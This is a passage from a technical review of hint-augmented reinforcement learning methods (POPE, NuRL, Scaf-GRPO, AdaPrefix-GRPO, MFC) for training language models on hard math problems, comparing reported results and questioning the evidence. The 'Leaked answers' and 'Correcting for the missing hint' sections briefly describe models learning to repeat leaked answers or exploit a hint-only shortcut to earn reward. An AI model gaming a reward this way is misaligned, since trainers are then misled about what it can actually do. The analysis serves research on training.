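Imitating the human solutions left the model worse at both competitions than before training. Qu and colleagues think that the solutions differ too much from the model's own way of reasoning, and that copying them disrupts that reasoning. When reinforcement learning followed the imitation, the model solved barely more of the hard problems than with reinforcement learning alone. These results concern human solutions in their original form, and solutions rewritten in the model's own style might do less damage.

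Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, tested their own version of POPE on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 595 MATH problems that the model had failed in all 64 rollouts. POPE raised the average pass rate on these problems from 0.7% to 6.8%, while GRPO raised it to 1.0%. But GRPO had only 64 attempts per problem, from four passes through the data with 16 rollouts each. At the starting pass rate, that means less than half a success per problem on average. The comparison shows that the model finds successes sooner with hints, but it doesn't show how much GRPO would have improved the pass rate in a longer run.

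### Abstract hints that the model writes itself

*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents NuRL, in which the model writes hints using only the final answer to each problem, not a worked solution. The model explains why the answer is correct, then turns the explanation into a general hint about the knowledge required, without giving the steps or the answer. It writes eight hints per problem in advance.

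NuRL begins with ordinary GRPO and adds hints only after scores stop rising. After that, when all eight rollouts for a problem fail, the model generates eight more, seven with a hint and one without. The rollout without a hint lowers the chance that all eight succeed. If they did, their rewards would be equal, just as when all eight fail, and GRPO would again have nothing to learn from.

On six benchmarks, NuRL raised average accuracy above GRPO's by 1.6 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 1.8 for OctoThinker-3B and 0.8 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. These are small gains, and the timing of the hints had a larger effect. The researchers varied it with the Llama model:

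| When the model gets hints | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never (GRPO) | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| On every problem, from the start | 53.4% | 24.8% |
| On every problem, after GRPO levels off | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| After zero-success groups, from the start | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| After zero-success groups, once GRPO levels off (NuRL) | 58.0% | 28.3% |

Three of the four schedules did worse than training without hints. Giving the model a hint on a problem it can already solve replaces useful practice with practice on a different, easier task.

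Chen and colleagues also report that NuRL raised pass@1024 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from about 64% with GRPO to 70%, and to 95% when the hints came from OpenAI's o4-mini. They take this as evidence that hints expand the range of problems the model can solve. However, GPQA questions have four answer options, so random guessing would almost certainly find the right one within 1,024 attempts. A score of 64% means that the model almost never varied its answer on the remaining questions. The rise to 95% could therefore reflect more varied answers as much as better reasoning.

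### From concepts to calculations

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model work without hints for the first 15% of training. Many early failures disappear during this time as the model learns the answer format and basic skills. After that, when every attempt in a group fails, the model gets hints that DeepSeek-R1 wrote with access to the solutions. The hints first give the relevant concept, then a plan, and finally a concrete calculation step. The model sees each kind of hint a little at a time, and the hints stop as soon as it succeeds.

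The successful rollout then replaces one of the failures in the group, so the model has a success to learn from. But the algorithm computes the update for the success with the hint in the prompt and the updates for the failures without it. The model is therefore only penalized on the plain problem, and any improvement there has to carry over from the hinted prompt.

Some of what a model learns with hints evidently carries over to benchmark problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with hints, compared with 45.2% after training with GRPO, and four other models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters gained 2.7 to 3.9 points. These scores come from one answer per problem at each method's best checkpoint, so the rise from 30.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 is a difference of four problems.

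Zhang and colleagues also counted "graduations", in which the model went from needing a hint to solving a problem alone. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had 2,670 graduations in the first 300 steps, while the same model trained with GRPO went from complete failure to success 1,123 times. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the counts were much closer, at 483 and 434. The two counts measure slightly different events, and both overstate lasting progress because resampling alone produces some of these changes.

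### Adjusting the prefix to the model's progress

A prefix that gives a 30% pass rate today may give 90% after some training, which leaves the model little to learn from it. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, therefore adjusts prefix length continuously to keep the average success rate near 50%, where p(1 − p) is highest. The method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, sets one base length for all problems, as a share of the solution. It then makes the prefix somewhat longer for problems that looked harder before training and shorter for easier ones.

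At regular intervals, the algorithm compares the success rates at its last two prefix lengths to estimate how strongly success depends on length. For example, if the model succeeded 70% of the time when given 60% of the solution, and 65% of the time when given 55%, each percentage point of prefix seems to add one point of success. Reaching a 50% success rate would then take a prefix of 40%. The algorithm limits each change to 5 points, so it shortens the prefix to 50% of the solution and measures again. Over roughly the last fifth of training, a cap on prefix length falls to zero, so the model finishes by practicing on the problems without any of the solution.

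On held-out problems from a difficult mathematics collection, AdaPrefix-GRPO reached 2.1 times GRPO's accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B and 1.6 times for Qwen3-1.7B, with the same amount of training computation. Part of the advantage may come from seeing the data more often. Rollouts that start in the middle of a solution are shorter, so the 1.7-billion-parameter model went through the data about 2.1 times with AdaPrefix-GRPO and once with GRPO. The training total also leaves out the computation used to measure difficulty beforehand. Beliaev argues that the gain comes more from the continuous adjustment than from the use of prefixes.

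### Problems with no success in 64 attempts

*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what happens to hard problems with and without help. Zhu and Han sampled 64 rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B for each of 2,000 competition problems, and the model failed every attempt on 147 of them. They then trained it on the full collection with GRPO for 1,200 steps, regularly testing it on those 147 problems with eight rollouts each. The share of these problems with at least one success rose to about 24% in the first 300 to 400 steps and did not rise further.

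Next they had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write a solution in steps. They showed the untrained Qwen model different shares of it and asked for a complete solution each time:

| Share of the teacher's solution in the prompt | Problems solved at least once in eight rollouts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

Given a quarter of the solution, the model produced a usable group for about a third of the problems. Even the whole solution did not always help, partly because the teacher had failed on 11 of the 147 problems.

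For training, Zhu and Han dropped those 11 and kept the 128 problems with the shortest texts. Their method, monotone frontier curriculum (MFC), sets a ceiling for each problem on how many steps of the solution the model may see. On every visit, it randomly picks a number of steps between zero and the ceiling. If at least half the rollouts succeed, that number becomes the new ceiling. Otherwise, the ceiling stays the same. For a solution with eight steps, the model starts with a one in nine chance of getting no help. After it succeeds with three steps shown, that chance rises to one in four. By the end of the run, about 60% of the practice was on problems without help, compared with 40% for an earlier method that raises the amount of help again after failures.

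The table compares the results for Qwen3-1.7B. The middle column covers 22 held-out problems that the base model had also failed in all 64 attempts, and the last one covers 90 AIME problems:

| Training | Average on nine benchmarks | Pass rate on 22 unsolved problems | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 0.6% | 57.8% |
| GRPO on all 2,000 problems | 44.3% | 23.9% | 60.0% |
| MFC on 128 unsolved problems | 47.3% | 31.8% | 70.0% |

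MFC did better with a sixteenth of the problems, and the ranking was the same with Qwen3-0.6B. The rise in pass@256 amounts to nine AIME problems, some of which could be lucky guesses.

However, MFC both adds hints and concentrates on the 128 hard problems, and the comparison does not separate these two effects. Both runs had 1,200 steps, so MFC gave each of its problems about 16 times as many rollouts as GRPO did. The main comparison does not include a run of plain GRPO on the hard problems alone, which might have done fairly well, as it did for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The experiment does show that GRPO on an ordinary mixture leaves most of these problems unsolved and that hints make them useful for training.

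### Correcting for the missing hint

Progress on a problem with a hint may not carry over to the same problem without it. Agrawal and colleagues show this with a policy that chooses between two ways of solving a problem. A shortcut always works with the hint and never without it, while a sound method works, say, 40% of the time with or without the hint. Training with the hint leads the policy to choose the shortcut every time, so it earns full reward in training but none when tested without the hint.

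Their remedy is importance sampling, the correction that trainers also use for old rollouts. It multiplies the credit for a rollout y by

π(y | problem) / π(y | problem and hint)

so a response that the hint made 100 times as likely keeps a hundredth of its credit. If p is the pass rate without the hint and q the pass rate with it, the average multiplier is p/q for successes and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for failures. In the opening example, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.3, successes keep 1/300 of their credit and the penalty for failures grows by 43%.

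Agrawal and colleagues prove that the exact correction is unbiased, meaning the average update is the same as if the model had practiced on the problem without the hint. This solves the mismatch but brings back part of the original difficulty. The hint makes successes 300 times as common, but the correction gives each one a 300th of the weight, so the average push is as weak as it was without the hint, though it may be steadier. The larger penalties don't change this, because averaged over all failures they push the model only very weakly toward a solution.

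The algorithm they ran is less strict than the proof, because it corrects each token separately instead of using the product over the whole response. If a total factor of 1/300 is spread evenly over 500 tokens, each token keeps about 99% of its credit. The tokens that depended most on the hint lose the most credit, and these may be the steps that the model could not find alone.

The results fit this tension. The table compares the corrected method with GRPO and with the researchers' version of POPE, on the hard training problems and on three sets of test problems:

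| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Hard set: GRPO | Hard set: POPE | Hard set: corrected | Test average: GRPO | Test average: POPE | Test average: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| 3B | 1.0% | 6.1% | 1.3% | 23.5% | 24.0% | 25.2% |
| 1.5B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 19.4% |

At every model size, the correction gave the best test average, but POPE did better on the hard problems themselves, by a wide margin for the 3-billion-parameter model. The paper suggests that small models have trouble carrying over what they learn with hints. Unlike POPE, two other uncorrected methods scored below GRPO on the test problems at the smaller sizes. The results for the two smaller models come from a single run each.

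Researchers also disagree about whether this correction is stable. Zhang and colleagues report that the ratio destabilized training in their experiments, so Scaf-GRPO keeps the hint in both the numerator and the denominator. Agrawal and colleagues found that training was stable with the correction and collapsed when they treated hinted rollouts as if they had come from the plain problem. Hint length could explain some of the difference, since longer hints allow larger corrections.

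### Dependence on hints

A model can learn to rely on help it won't have later. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* measures this on training problems.

The 2026 paper covers two methods that train with hints. QuestA uses hinted questions, while the newer ASH mixes hinted and plain ones. Removing the hint lowered pass@8 by 27.3% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with QuestA and by 21.3% for the same model trained with ASH. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the drops were 10.8% and 8.1%.

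Some drop is inevitable, because a useful hint helps any model that hasn't mastered the problem. The comparison between the methods is more informative. It suggests that practice on problems without hints reduces the dependence, which is the purpose of POPE's equal mix of problems with and without hints, and of the gradual withdrawal of hints in AdaPrefix-GRPO and MFC. The smaller model depended more on the hint with both methods.

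Giving hints too early seems to make them less effective. When Scaf-GRPO gave hints from the first step, the average score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 50.9% to about 46%, close to GRPO's 45.2%. Waiting periods between 10% and 40% of training all worked about equally well. NuRL, from a separate research group using different models, also compared schedules and found that hints help most after the model has stopped improving without them.

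### Leaked answers

A hint can also give away too much. Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of hint, and accuracy fell as the hints revealed more about the answer. Abstract hints worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, a full explanation, and the answer itself. Models that saw the answer learned to repeat it for the reward, which didn't help them on the test. Explanations often had the same effect because they mentioned the answer.

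Results for partial solutions are less consistent. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prefixes raised the pass rate on the hard training problems to 6.2%, while written hints raised it to only 2.7%, both with the correction. The results may conflict because NuRL's partial solutions came from a small model working backward from the answer, and some of their reasoning was probably wrong, whereas the prefixes came from the reference solutions in MATH.

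Even those prefixes can give away the answer. The method lengthens them until the model succeeds, and the last of its five levels is the complete solution, which the model only has to rephrase. MFC also starts with the complete solution available. Success at that level shows that the model can copy, and it is useful only if the model later succeeds with less help. Choosing the shortest prefix that works limits how much is given away, but a model can still guess the answer from the prefix and earn the full reward.

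### The teacher's share of the gains

Most of these methods use information from a person or a stronger model, so the gains might come from indirectly copying the teacher. Zhu and Han tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2's full solutions to the same 128 problems. It averaged 39.8% on the nine benchmarks, well below the 47.3% for MFC. They conclude that the gains do not come from copying the teacher's solutions.

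This rules out simple imitation as an explanation, at least for such a small set of solutions. The teacher's knowledge may still have mattered, because MFC used the same solutions to produce its first successes. Hints that the model writes itself are a better test of whether that knowledge matters. In NuRL, the Llama model's own hints raised its average accuracy by 1.6 points over GRPO, and hints from o4-mini raised it by 3.4, so about half of the gain did not need a stronger model. In Scaf-GRPO, accuracy was about 4% higher, in relative terms, with hints from DeepSeek-R1 than with hints from the weaker Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. But Agrawal and colleagues found that hints from a stronger model worked no better than those Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for itself.

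Part of a hint's effect may not depend on its content. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* describes adding the same pattern to the model's internal activity for every question, to imitate the general effect of a hint. This recovered about half of the improvement from hints. Hints may therefore work partly by changing how the model approaches any problem, for example by making it plan more carefully. Training with hints from unrelated problems would help separate this effect from the effect of the information in the hint.

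Hints the model writes itself still require the correct answer, and the other methods require a worked solution. POPE uses human-written solutions, AdaPrefix-GRPO uses solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and MFC has to discard problems its teacher cannot solve. A solution in the prompt helps only if the model can understand and continue it. Qu and colleagues expect that some problems require knowledge the model lacks entirely, and that the model may have to train directly on the solutions to these problems.
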